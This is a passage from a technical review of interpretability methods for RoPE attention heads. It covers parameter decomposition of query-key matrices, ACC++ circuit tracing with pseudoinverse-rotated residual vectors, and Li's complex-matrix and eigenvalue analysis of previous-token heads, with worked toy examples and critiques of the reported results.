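| 2 | At least weak | Weak, and only very recent boundaries |
| 3 | At least weak | Unclear; fewer types of token, mostly nearby |
| 4 | Little or none | Many tokens back |
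| 5 | At least weak | A few tokens back |

Most heads in the table attend to boundaries that are fairly close, even though the interaction is often strongest further away. Competition between pairs, which Bushnaq and colleagues suggest as a possible reason, could produce this mismatch. Here is an example with invented scores, in which k:119 is active on the commas but not on the previous word:

| Contribution to the score | Previous word (τ = 1) | Comma at τ = 5 | Comma at τ = 20 |
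|---|---|---|---|
| q:316 with k:329 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| q:316 with k:119 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The boundary pair on its own would give the distant comma 2.7 times as much weight as the nearer one. After adding the recent-token pair, the nearer comma gets 2.7 times as much weight as the distant one, and the previous word gets more than both. The head therefore doesn't necessarily attend at the distance where a pair's curve peaks. Predicting where it attends requires adding up the curves of all the active pairs and then applying softmax.

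Head 4 fits this explanation. It is the only head without a clear preference for recent tokens, and it keeps attending to boundaries many tokens back. Head 1 is harder to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues count it among the heads whose boundary interaction is strongest at larger offsets, but they describe its effect at offset 0. The head's strong attention to the previous token may hide what the boundary pair does further away.

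Unlike k:329, the key piece k:119 is active on only some tokens, so the height of its curve matters as well as the shape. Raising the whole curve by a constant would favour punctuation over other tokens at every distance, and softmax would not cancel this. Standardising the curve can hide its height because it moves the zero line.

Bushnaq and colleagues base their account of the boundary behaviour on the curves and individual prompts, which are weaker evidence than they have for recent tokens. They suspect the model uses the information to close brackets, continue lists and tell whether a word is inside a quotation, but they did not trace how later layers use it.

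### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour depends on the content of both tokens. Query piece q:308 is active on linking verbs (copulas) such as "is", "seems" and "remain". It is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it was found that" or "there is a problem". After "she", "he" or "they", it is usually active but causally unimportant.

The key pieces explain the difference. q:308 interacts most strongly with k:218, which is active on "it", and k:485, which is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". In "she is", neither key piece activates strongly on "she", so q:308 adds little to that token's score. Both interactions are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5. Although both key pieces respond to "it", they aren't interchangeable. In one prompt containing "make it probable", the interaction with k:218 produced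 attention to "it", but the interaction with k:485 did not.

Bushnaq and colleagues say the static strength of both pairs depends on offset. For "it", at least, this dependence is too weak to limit attention to nearby words. In some prompts, a verb attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the pair's data-dependent strength was often high even at large offsets. The activations multiply the static-strength curve without changing its shape, so the curve must still have been clearly positive at those offsets. Bushnaq and colleagues call the detector "overzealous" and leave open whether it is crude because the layer comes early in the model or because the model is too small to learn a better one.

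If the curve had fallen to zero within a few tokens, many of these errors would have been avoided, since "it" and its verb are usually close together, but the pair would have been harder to find in the static matrix, W_QK(0). As it is, the static matrix would probably show the match between linking verbs and "it" if the curve is also high at offset 0. For q:316 and k:329, as for Wendler's hand-built head, the static matrix would not show a preference for recent tokens. It can therefore be adequate for one pair of pieces and inadequate for another in the same head.

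### How far the pieces can be trusted

Every curve depends on the decomposition behind it. With all the pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original, so the pieces together reproduce the weights well. The claim that only a few pieces matter on any token is less well supported, because keeping only those with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

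Removing combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can also change the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the original and altered predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when an optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of removals, and 40.2 when it had 320. The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every combination, because an unrestricted optimiser can add up many small effects that are normally harmless.

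Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gave noticeably different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar one from another run and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical pieces. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. This average doesn't show whether large pieces such as q:316 appear in every run. If they don't, another run could divide the same W_QK(τ) into pairs with different curves that still add up to nearly the same scores. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there must be a single correct decomposition.

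A piece that is nearly always important may combine several preferences that a person would want to see separately. Training rewards splitting a piece when its parts matter on different tokens. But two pieces that are both needed everywhere incur about twice the penalty of one, so training favours merging them if a single piece can serve both functions, which is possible whenever the two have the same read vector. The piece q:316 could be such a combination, and its role in attending to both recent tokens and boundaries is consistent with that.

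The method also needs a lot of computation for such a small model. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. The number of pairs, which is the number of query pieces times the number of key pieces, will be another difficulty in larger models. Even in this small model, the published plots highlight only ten of the 720 pairs.

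The short context also limits which effects of rotation the curves can show. A plane as slow as Gemma's plane 119 turns by only about a tenth of a radian over 512 tokens, so the curves would not show the drift that eventually reverses its preference for the BOS marker. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use on models that people care about. The paper is more cautious and suggests that scaling up may require a better search for damaging removals and better predictions of causal importance. Calculating the curves would still take little compute, since each point on a curve for a 128-dimensional head is a sum of 64 cosines.

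## Keeping one fixed matrix by rotating the token vectors instead

Bushnaq and colleagues let the query-key matrix change with distance and leave the residual vectors as they are. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Gabriel Franco, Azalea Rohr, Lucas Tassis and Mark Crovella instead keep the static matrix W_QK(0) and transform the residual vectors before applying it. This is part of ACC++, their method for tracing which earlier parts of a model caused a head to attend to a particular token. Unlike leaving the rotation out, this construction gives the exact score at every distance.

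### Building the rotation into the residual vector

RoPE rotates the query W_Q x_i by R(i). To get the same result without a rotation, one needs a new residual vector x̃_i whose ordinary query is already the rotated one:

W_Q x̃_i = R(i) W_Q x_i

W_Q has far more columns than rows, so many vectors satisfy this equation, provided that the rows of W_Q are linearly independent (W_Q has full rank). The pseudoinverse W_Q† = W_Qᵀ(W_Q W_Qᵀ)⁻¹ picks out the shortest. Since W_Q W_Q† is the identity, the vector

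x̃_i = W_Q† R(i) W_Q x_i

has the required query. The key side works in the same way, with x̃_j = W_K† R(j) W_K x_j. Putting both vectors into the static matrix gives

x̃_iᵀ W_QK x̃_j = (R(i) W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R(j) W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK(τ) x_j

which is the original score.

The ACC++ paper writes W_Q and W_K with one row per residual coordinate and puts the query token's vector on the left as a row. In that layout, the two transformations are

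M_d = W_Q R_d W_Q† and M_s = (W_Kᵀ)† R_sᵀ W_Kᵀ

where d stands for the destination (the query token) and s for the source (the key token). The score is x_dᵀ M_d W_Q W_Kᵀ M_s x_s. Written out, the matrices between the two vectors are W_Q R_d (W_Q† W_Q)(W_Kᵀ (W_Kᵀ)†) R_sᵀ W_Kᵀ. Both brackets are the identity, which leaves W_Q R_d R_sᵀ W_Kᵀ, the matrix for that distance.

The full-rank condition excludes some heads. In Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, W_Q reads a single constant and can only produce multiples of one query. Rotating that query gives a vector that W_Q can't produce from any residual vector, so x̃_i doesn't exist.

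Rows that are almost dependent also cause numerical trouble. The usual measure of this is the condition number, a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. The ACC++ team calculated it for W_Q and W_K in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. It was always below 1,000 and usually much lower. At 1,000, a calculation can lose about three of the roughly seven digits of precision in 32-bit arithmetic, so the reconstructed scores should still be accurate.

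### Absorbing biases

In models with fixed query and key biases, such as Qwen2.5, the query is W_Q x_i + b_Q. Because W_Q W_Q† is the identity, b_Q equals W_Q W_Q† b_Q, and the query becomes

W_Q (x_i + c_Q), with c_Q = W_Q† b_Q

The bias is now a constant vector added to the residual vector. For example, if W_Q = diag(2, 1) and b_Q = (2, 3), then c_Q = (1, 3). With c_K = W_K† b_K on the key side, the score without rotation is (x_i + c_Q)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + c_K).

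Pythia has both biases and RoPE. RoPE rotates the query after the model has added the bias, so c_Q must be added to x_i before the transformation: x̃_i = W_Q† R(i) W_Q (x_i + c_Q). *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a short companion post, describes the two steps as translating and rotating before projecting.

The rotation also changes the effect of the query and key biases. Besides the usual term, the expanded score contains x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_τ b_K, b_Qᵀ R_τ W_K x_j and b_Qᵀ R_τ b_K. Without RoPE, the first and last of these are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. With RoPE, both vary with distance. The last term is a position kernel, since it depends only on the biases and the distance. Cheng and colleagues attribute the nearly constant queries and keys of Qwen2.5's fixed-distance heads mostly to large biases, which would make this term large.

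### Tracing the cause of an attention choice

ACC++ replaces ACC, a method from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). For rotary models, ACC used a separate query-key matrix at each offset, and it handled biases by adding an extra coordinate equal to 1 to every vector. A 20-token prompt could therefore require decomposing up to 20 matrices per head. ACC++ needs only one singular value decomposition per head, whatever the prompt's length.

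Earlier components can influence the head along the directions given by the singular vectors. Because the transformation is linear, x̃_i is a sum, like the residual vector, with one term for each earlier component (the token embedding, an attention head or a feed-forward layer). ACC++ projects each term onto each query-side singular vector u_k and treats every combination of component and direction as a candidate signal. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives about 9,200 candidates on the query side.

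Each candidate i adds an amount C_ij to the score of each key token j. To estimate how much it contributes to the attention weight on the chosen token s, ACC++ uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effect of small changes while all the scores grow from zero to their actual values:

IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)] dt

Here p_j(t) is the attention weight on token j when every score is t times its actual value. The bracket is positive only if the candidate raises the score of token s by more than it raises the weighted average score over all tokens. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

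ACC++ then removes candidates in order of credit, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens available to the query, or 0.125 for a query with 20 tokens. On the key side, ACC++ removes what a component wrote along a direction from all the competing tokens at once. It reports the removed candidates as signals. It then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads it finds, producing a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are signals.

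ACC also differed in choosing the components and the directions separately, so its signals covered more dimensions. Another difference is that it replaced softmax with "relative attention", the chosen token's score minus the unweighted average of the other tokens' scores. That average gives a token with almost no attention the same weight as the main competitor.

A traced signal is causal in the limited sense that removing it, with everything else held fixed, would lower this head's attention to this token. The model's answer might not change. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write its signal. The greedy search might not find the smallest possible set, because it fixes the order of removal at the start.

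### Results on indirect object identification

The main test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The table gives the average size of the graphs.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
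| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The ACC++ paper describes the graphs as two to ten times smaller, but the reduction on this task ranges from 1.6-fold for Pythia's nodes to 33-fold for Gemma's edges. The single matrix can't be the main reason the graphs shrank. GPT-2 has no RoPE and so never needed a matrix per offset, yet it lost 76% of its edges, compared with 58% for Pythia, which does use RoPE. The more precise candidates and the real softmax are more likely causes.

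The smaller graphs matched circuits from earlier research about as well as ACC's did, which is evidence that they aren't incomplete. Removing or amplifying the traced signals also changed performance on the task far more than doing the same to random signals. Most signals used only one singular direction.

To find out what the signals represent, the team collected the 40 text passages in which each signal was strongest and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of these passages and 20 random ones. The team counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones, at a false discovery rate of at most 5%. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is weak, because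 even a vague description can do better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

We can't tell from these three models whether RoPE causes the lower shares in Pythia and Gemma. Gemma is also more than ten times as large as the other two models, and all three had different training data.

For example, when GPT-2 processes "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a head in a late layer attends from the last word to "Kelly". The method found that four earlier heads had marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the indirect object comes first in the sentence, the same head receives different signals, whose descriptions refer more loosely to parallel structure.

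### What happens to the singular vectors

Keeping the matrix fixed moves the position dependence into the token vectors, as a small example shows. Suppose a head has one rotary plane, with W_Q = diag(2, 1), W_K equal to the identity and θ = 1. The static matrix is diag(2, 1), and its first singular vector is (1, 0) on both sides. At position m, a token with residual vector (a, b) has the query (2a, b). Rotating this query and multiplying by the inverse of W_Q gives a vector whose first coordinate is a cos m − ½b sin m. The first singular vector therefore corresponds to the direction (cos m, −½ sin m) in the original residual stream, which changes with m.

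| Position of the query token | Residual direction read by the first singular vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.54, −0.42) |
| 2 | (−0.42, −0.45) |
| 3 | (−0.99, −0.07) |

With a clockwise rotation, the second coordinates are positive, so position 1 gives (0.54, 0.42) and position 3 gives (−0.99, 0.07). A feature along (1, 0) contributes 1 to this signal at position 0 and −0.99 at position 3. The matrix is now the same at every position, but its singular vectors no longer correspond to fixed directions in the residual stream.

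The transformation can also change a vector's length, so it isn't always a pure rotation. At position 1, it turns the vector (1, 0) into (0.54, 1.68), which is 1.77 times as long. It preserves length only when W_Q applies the same scaling to the coordinates that the transformation mixes.

The way a score divides among the singular vectors also varies. Suppose the query token and the key token both have the residual vector (1, 0) and stand next to each other. Their score is 2 cos 1, or 1.08, wherever they are in the text, but the two singular vectors share it differently:

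| Positions of query and key | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First singular vector | 1.08 | −0.45 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| Second singular vector | 0.00 | 1.53 | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Score | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Within one prompt, this does not harm the tracing. The positions are fixed, the contributions add up to the true score, and removing a signal has the calculated effect on attention. But comparing signals from different positions causes problems.

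The ACC++ team makes such comparisons when it groups prompts by the edges and singular vectors in their graphs. For 3,000 IOI prompts in 15 wordings, GPT-2's graphs fell into two groups by name order, while Pythia's grouped mainly by wording. Changing the wording often moves the names to other positions, so the same computation in Pythia could use different singular vectors and count as a different circuit. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Gemma also uses RoPE and its graphs didn't group clearly by wording. Adding the same few words to the start of every prompt and tracing again would show how much position contributes.

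The search for passages has a related problem, because the published formula uses untransformed residual vectors. It scores a pair of tokens by (x_i · p)(q · x_j), where x_i and x_j are the tokens' residual vectors and p and q are the signal's two directions. In the toy head, this formula would give high scores to tokens along (1, 0) even at position 3, where such a token lowers the signal. Transforming the vectors first would correct the score, but the 40 passages could still include tokens from positions where the signal has different meanings. Either problem could make signals in rotary models harder to describe. Signals in slowly rotating planes would be little affected, because the passages are only 32 tokens long.

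### Putting the whole rotation on one side

Some of this variation is avoidable. It arises because ACC++ rotates each token by its position in the text, whereas the score depends only on the offset. One can leave the query token's vector alone and apply the whole relative rotation to the key token:

x̃_j = W_K† R_τ W_K x_j

The score is again exactly x_iᵀ W_QK x̃_j because W_K W_K† is the identity, which requires only that W_K have full rank. The query-side singular vectors now read the same residual directions at every position. In the toy head, the first singular vector contributes 1.08 and the second contributes 0 for every adjacent pair of these tokens.

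The key-side vectors still change with distance. In the toy head, the first one is (cos τ, sin τ), which is (0.54, 0.84) for the previous token and (−0.99, 0.14) three tokens back. Rotating only the query keeps the key-side vectors fixed and makes the query-side vectors change instead. If both sides were fixed, the score would be the same at every distance.

This version needs more computation to score all pairs in a text, because each key token needs a new vector for every query that attends to it. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 transformed vectors instead of 2n. ACC++ studies one query at a time, so it would need only one vector per key token for each query. It would still need only one decomposition per head.

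### Is offset 0 the right place to decompose the matrix?

Even with the rotation on one side, the singular vectors still come from W_QK(0). The reason to use them is evidence that singular vectors tend to align with features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model in which every token is a sum of known features and a head should attend when the query token has a particular feature and the key token has another. After training, the first singular vectors pointed along these two features. They prove that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the features were as unevenly spread as those they measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy model stayed above 0.75.

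They repeated the experiment with RoPE in what they call a preliminary study. The head had five rotary planes with frequencies from 1 to 0.025, and tokens could occupy any of 16 positions. Three pairs of features were meant to attract attention equally at all distances, and a fourth in proportion to cos(0.398τ), where 0.398 is the frequency of the second-fastest plane. All four pairs lined up with singular vectors of the static matrix. Training placed the first three pairs in the slower planes and the fourth in the plane with the matching frequency.

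The result is encouraging for heads that match content through slow planes, but the fourth pair is an easy case because its target is highest at τ = 0, where the static matrix is exact. A head that attends to a feature one or two tokens back may show no sign of doing so at τ = 0.

The following invented head has this problem. In a plane with θ = 1, a query token with feature A has the query (1, 0), and a key token with feature B has the key (0, 1), so the pair's score is sin τ. Suppose training also left a little noise in the weights, so that an unrelated direction N gives the query (0, 0.01) and another unrelated direction M gives the key (0.02, 0).

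| Pair of directions | Score at τ = 0 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.84 |
| A and M | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| N and B | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The static matrix has two singular values, 0.02 and 0.01. The first pairs A with M and the second pairs N with B, so neither shows the match the head performs. At τ = 1, the largest singular value of W_QK(τ) is about 0.84, and its singular vectors are almost exactly A and B.

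The fixed-matrix construction still produces the right score. If the query token is at position 1 and the key token is at position 0, the transformed query token has a component of about 84 along N, a direction absent from the original token. Multiplying 84 by the singular value 0.01 gives 0.84. ACC++ would correctly identify the component that wrote feature A but would assign the signal to the direction N. The condition numbers of W_Q and W_K in this head are 100 and 50, well inside the range that the ACC++ team reports. Limiting condition numbers to 1,000 limits numerical error but doesn't ensure that the singular vectors are meaningful.

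Franco and colleagues also looked at a trained rotary model, Pythia-160M. In 12 heads that take part in the IOI task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention to the relevant token. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so the basis fits these heads better than an arbitrary one. But the test used a single prompt, so it couldn't show whether a head uses the same singular vectors when its tokens appear at other positions.

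The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values. Franco and colleagues take this as evidence that the concentration isn't just a result of a few singular values being large. In a rotary head, this pattern could also indicate the problem in the invented example, where a tiny singular value accounts for the entire score. One could check by decomposing W_QK(τ) at the offset between the two tokens, as ACC did, and seeing whether the same match appears under a large singular value. The check matters most for previous-token heads, because they depend on fast planes, which turn furthest between offsets 0 and 1.

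## Splitting the matrix by frequency into symmetric and directional parts

The singular vectors of W_QK(0) can miss a match that a head makes one token back. Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, examines how much of a previous-token head this static matrix captures and what it leaves out. Li describes each rotary plane by one complex matrix. Only its real part enters the static matrix, so one can measure the imaginary part separately, delete it from a trained head or penalise it during training.

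### One complex matrix for each plane

A pair of coordinates (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and rotating the pair by an angle α multiplies this number by e^(iα). Let g₁ and g₂ be the two rows of W_Q that belong to plane t, written as columns, and let h₁ and h₂ be the corresponding rows of W_K. With g = g₁ + i g₂ and h = h₁ + i h₂, Li's matrix is

M_t = g h̄ᵀ = (g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ) + i (g₂h₁ᵀ − g₁h₂ᵀ)

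where h̄ is h with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The first bracket is A_t and the second is B_t, the two fixed matrices that describe a plane at every offset. The query-key matrix is then

W_QK(τ) = Σ_t Re(e^(iτθ_t) M_t) = Σ_t [cos(τθ_t) Re M_t − sin(τθ_t) Im M_t]

plus one fixed matrix for any unrotated coordinates. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), which is about making attention cheaper, writes the rotary score in the same form, with one cosine and one sine coefficient for each plane.

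The static matrix contains only the real parts and the unrotated block. RoPE rotates a quarter of each head's coordinates in Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4B, two of the models Li studied, and all of the coordinates in Llama-3-8B.

Only the sine terms change sign with the offset, so only they can distinguish a token before the query from the same token after it. For a query token x and a key token y, this gives

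s(τ) − s(−τ) = −2 Σ_t sin(τθ_t) xᵀ (Im M_t) y

(Li's version has no minus sign because it counts the previous token as −1.) The earlier example of a fast plane, with query (1, 0), key (0.54, 0.84) and θ = 1, splits like this:

| Offset τ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine part | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Sine part | −0.77 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full score | −0.99 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |

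Without the sine part, the highest score in this example moves from the previous token to the current one. The sine part is not needed to distinguish the previous token from the next one, because the causal mask already excludes the tokens at −1 and −2.

### Asymmetry of content and asymmetry of position

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part makes the score change when the two tokens swap roles. If a head attends from nouns to adjectives but not from adjectives to nouns, this part must be nonzero. Li's antisymmetric share is the sum of the squared entries of the antisymmetric part, divided by the same sum for M. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix, 1 for an antisymmetric one and about a half for a random one.

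In a plain head, the antisymmetric share accounts for all of the score's dependence on direction, including what W_QK does with position vectors. In a rotary head it doesn't, because the sign of the offset can change the score even when the tokens keep their roles as query and key. In Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, for example, W_QK(τ) is a multiple of c cᵀ at every offset τ, where c is the component that all tokens share. Each of these matrices is symmetric, and the head attends to the previous token only because the multiple is largest at τ = 1.

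In most trained heads, the symmetric part makes up more than half of the static matrix. O'Desky measured this share in fourteen models, including two with RoPE. For random weights with N residual dimensions, the expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2N), just over half. Between 76 and 99% of heads exceed it, depending on the model.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, link the symmetry of the query-key matrix to the training task. When a model learns to predict token i from token j, the update to the matrix includes a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ. A model that fills in gaps using text on both sides also learns to predict j from i, which adds roughly the transpose, so the sum tends towards symmetry. A model that predicts only the next token doesn't get this second update. Saponati and colleagues found more symmetry in gap-filling models than in next-token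 models across several model families. Their derivation uses the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, without a rotation, so it doesn't explain how the imaginary parts develop in RoPE models.

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) splits the scores instead of the weights. For each pair of tokens in a text, filtering is the average of the two scores, one in each direction, and routing is half their difference. Only 48 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 Large have more routing than filtering. In Pythia-410M, the median ratio of routing to filtering is 0.39, which corresponds to an antisymmetric share of about 0.13.

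They also removed each part from GPT-2 Large. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 14.1 to 985 without routing and to 12,034 without filtering. Both versions predict text so poorly that the twelvefold difference is hard to interpret. The comparison is more informative when some of each part remains. Keeping only the eight largest singular components of the routing part gave a perplexity of 18, while doing the same to the filtering part gave 88.

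The causal mask also complicates both results. In every pair of scores, one is for an earlier token attending to a later one. The mask always blocks that score, so nothing in training pushed it toward a sensible value. Removing the routing part replaces the score the model uses with the average of that score and the blocked one, so the resulting damage doesn't measure how much the model relies on direction.

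### Complex eigenvalues and what random weights give

Li's other measure of the static matrix is D_head, the complex-eigenvalue share, which is larger when imaginary parts make up more of the eigenvalues' total size. A real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so it stretches, shrinks or reverses its eigenvectors. A real matrix with complex eigenvalues rotates some vectors. For example, the right-angle turn J has the eigenvalues i and −i.

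The complex-eigenvalue share can differ from the antisymmetric share. The earlier matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has an antisymmetric share of 0.49, but its complex-eigenvalue share is zero because both its eigenvalues are 1.

D_head can contain information about RoPE even though the static matrix omits every imaginary part Im M_t, because the weights that give a head a preferred distance may also affect the real parts. Two invented heads, each with a single plane and θ = 1, show when this happens. The first head uses a token's two coordinates as its query and rotates them one radian anticlockwise to get its key. The second reads only a component c, of length one, that all tokens share, and produces the query (1, 0) and the key (0.54, 0.84).

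| | Head that turns content | Head that reads a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Static matrix | Rotation by one radian | 0.54 c cᵀ |
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 0.54 + 0.84i and 0.54 − 0.84i | 0.54 |
| Antisymmetric share | 0.71 | 0 |
| Score between identical tokens of length one | cos(τ − 1) | cos(τ − 1), if they lie along c |

Both heads favour the previous token by the same amount, but only the first has complex eigenvalues in its static matrix. A high D_head can therefore indicate a positional head, but a head with a low D_head may also be positional.

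Interpreting D_head also requires a baseline. Li uses the Ginibre ensemble of matrices with independent random entries. Most eigenvalues of these matrices are complex, so a high complex-eigenvalue share can arise without training. Before training, the two Pythia models whose history Li followed had a median D_head of 0.61. The imaginary parts Im M_t made up half of the total squared size of the M_t, again as expected by chance.

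### Seven models with three position schemes

Li computed D_head for every head in seven trained models and ranked the heads within each model. The table shows where the five strongest previous-token heads rank. A percentile of 0.89 means that the head has a higher D_head than 89% of the heads in its model.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of the top five | Association across all heads |
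|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Added vectors | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Added vectors | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Added vectors | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The strongest previous-token heads have unusually many complex eigenvalues under RoPE and unusually few under the other schemes. GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64 dimensions per head, so head size doesn't explain the difference. The difference remained when Li varied the number of top heads.

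The statistical evidence isn't very strong, though it is as strong as seven models allow. Of the 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, only the actual RoPE grouping separates the percentiles this well, so p = 1/35, or 0.029. The test also treats the two Pythia models as independent, though they come from one family. Counting them as one would leave two RoPE families out of six, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067. The sample also includes only one ALiBi model. Li reports a much smaller p-value for the head-level test, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, but treats it as descriptive because heads in the same model aren't independent.

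The result depends on looking at the strongest heads. The last column gives the correlation between D_head and how much a head attends to the previous token, controlling for the antisymmetric share. This correlation is about the same in OPT-1.3B and BLOOM as in Pythia-410m and Llama. Li attributes it to small differences among the many heads that hardly attend to the previous token. In a model with added vectors or ALiBi, searching for previous-token heads by high D_head would therefore find the wrong heads.

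A figure in O'Desky's survey groups the models differently. The symmetric part of a head's matrix has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, but one group can have a larger total magnitude than the other. The two groups nearly balance in 50 to 55% of heads in the RoPE and ALiBi models, compared with 6 to 34% in the models with added position vectors. In most models with added position vectors, the positive group is larger in the majority of heads. This may be because positive eigenvalues help a head match neighbouring position vectors, which resemble each other. RoPE and ALiBi don't provide such vectors. O'Desky didn't test this explanation, and the models also differ in family and training data.

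### Does the static matrix reflect the rotation?

If D_head is high in previous-token heads because of the rotation, then measures of the rotation should account for D_head's correlation with previous-token attention. Li used two such measures. The first is the share of M_t that is imaginary, which correlates with previous-token attention at 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. The second is the average frequency of the imaginary part, which is higher in Llama's previous-token heads. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues' finding of fast-plane heads in Gemma. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) extends the pattern to all heads and layers by treating each plane as a small head.

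After Li controlled for both measures, the correlation in the table's last column fell from 0.35 to 0.14 in Pythia-410m, from 0.50 to 0.31 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.33 to almost zero in Llama. These are reductions of 61%, 38% and 98%, but a method based entirely on ranks gives 47%, 10% and 70%.

Li calls this shared-variance evidence. D_head and the two rotation measures all come from the same W_Q and W_K, so a close statistical relation between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. One of Li's two kinds of control used made-up rotary planes in the three models with added vectors. The resulting measure had no significant correlation with previous-token attention, so the calculation doesn't indicate rotation where there is none.

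The other control shuffled which rotary coordinates form a pair and which frequency each pair has. This leaves the static matrix unchanged and should destroy most of the phase information, but the shuffled measures still reduced the correlation by 31 to 38% on average. The unshuffled measure reduced it by 61% in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039) and by 38% in Pythia-1.4B, where the difference from the shuffled result wasn't significant. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from how the head divides its weights between rotated and unrotated coordinates, not from the angles within each plane, and Li advises caution about the claim that the angles matter.

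Li suggests using the imaginary share to flag positional heads in RoPE models from the weights alone. With correlations of about 0.5, it is useful for deciding which heads to inspect first, but not for classifying them.

### Deleting the imaginary part of a trained head

A more direct test is to set Im M_t to zero for every plane in one head and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The static matrix stays the same, but the head's position curve becomes symmetric around offset 0, like the cosine row in the fast-plane table.

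Li made this edit to each head of the three RoPE models, one at a time, and measured the loss on repeated sequences, which a model can predict by induction. An induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head, so editing a previous-token head should raise the loss most. In each model, the head with the largest effect was the strongest or second-strongest previous-token head.

| Model | Rank as a previous-token head | Induction loss | Typical probability of the right token |
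|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 1 of 384 | 0.52 → 2.24 | 0.59 → 0.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 | 0.57 → 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.40 |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean probability. The chance of picking heads of these ranks at random in all three models is about 1 in 80 million, so the match is not a coincidence. But the abstract's claim that the edit "eliminates induction" is too strong, because Pythia-1.4B and Llama still assign the right token a probability of a third or more.

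The effect is concentrated in a few heads. Between 92 and 99% of heads, depending on the model, changed the loss by less than 0.01. These include other heads that attend mostly to the previous token, perhaps because several heads do the same job and can compensate for one another. Llama's strongest previous-token head also had no effect, which Li attributes to its position in the first layer, supposedly too early to supply an induction head. That explanation is doubtful, because a later layer can read anything an earlier one has written, and the previous-token head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model was also in the first layer.

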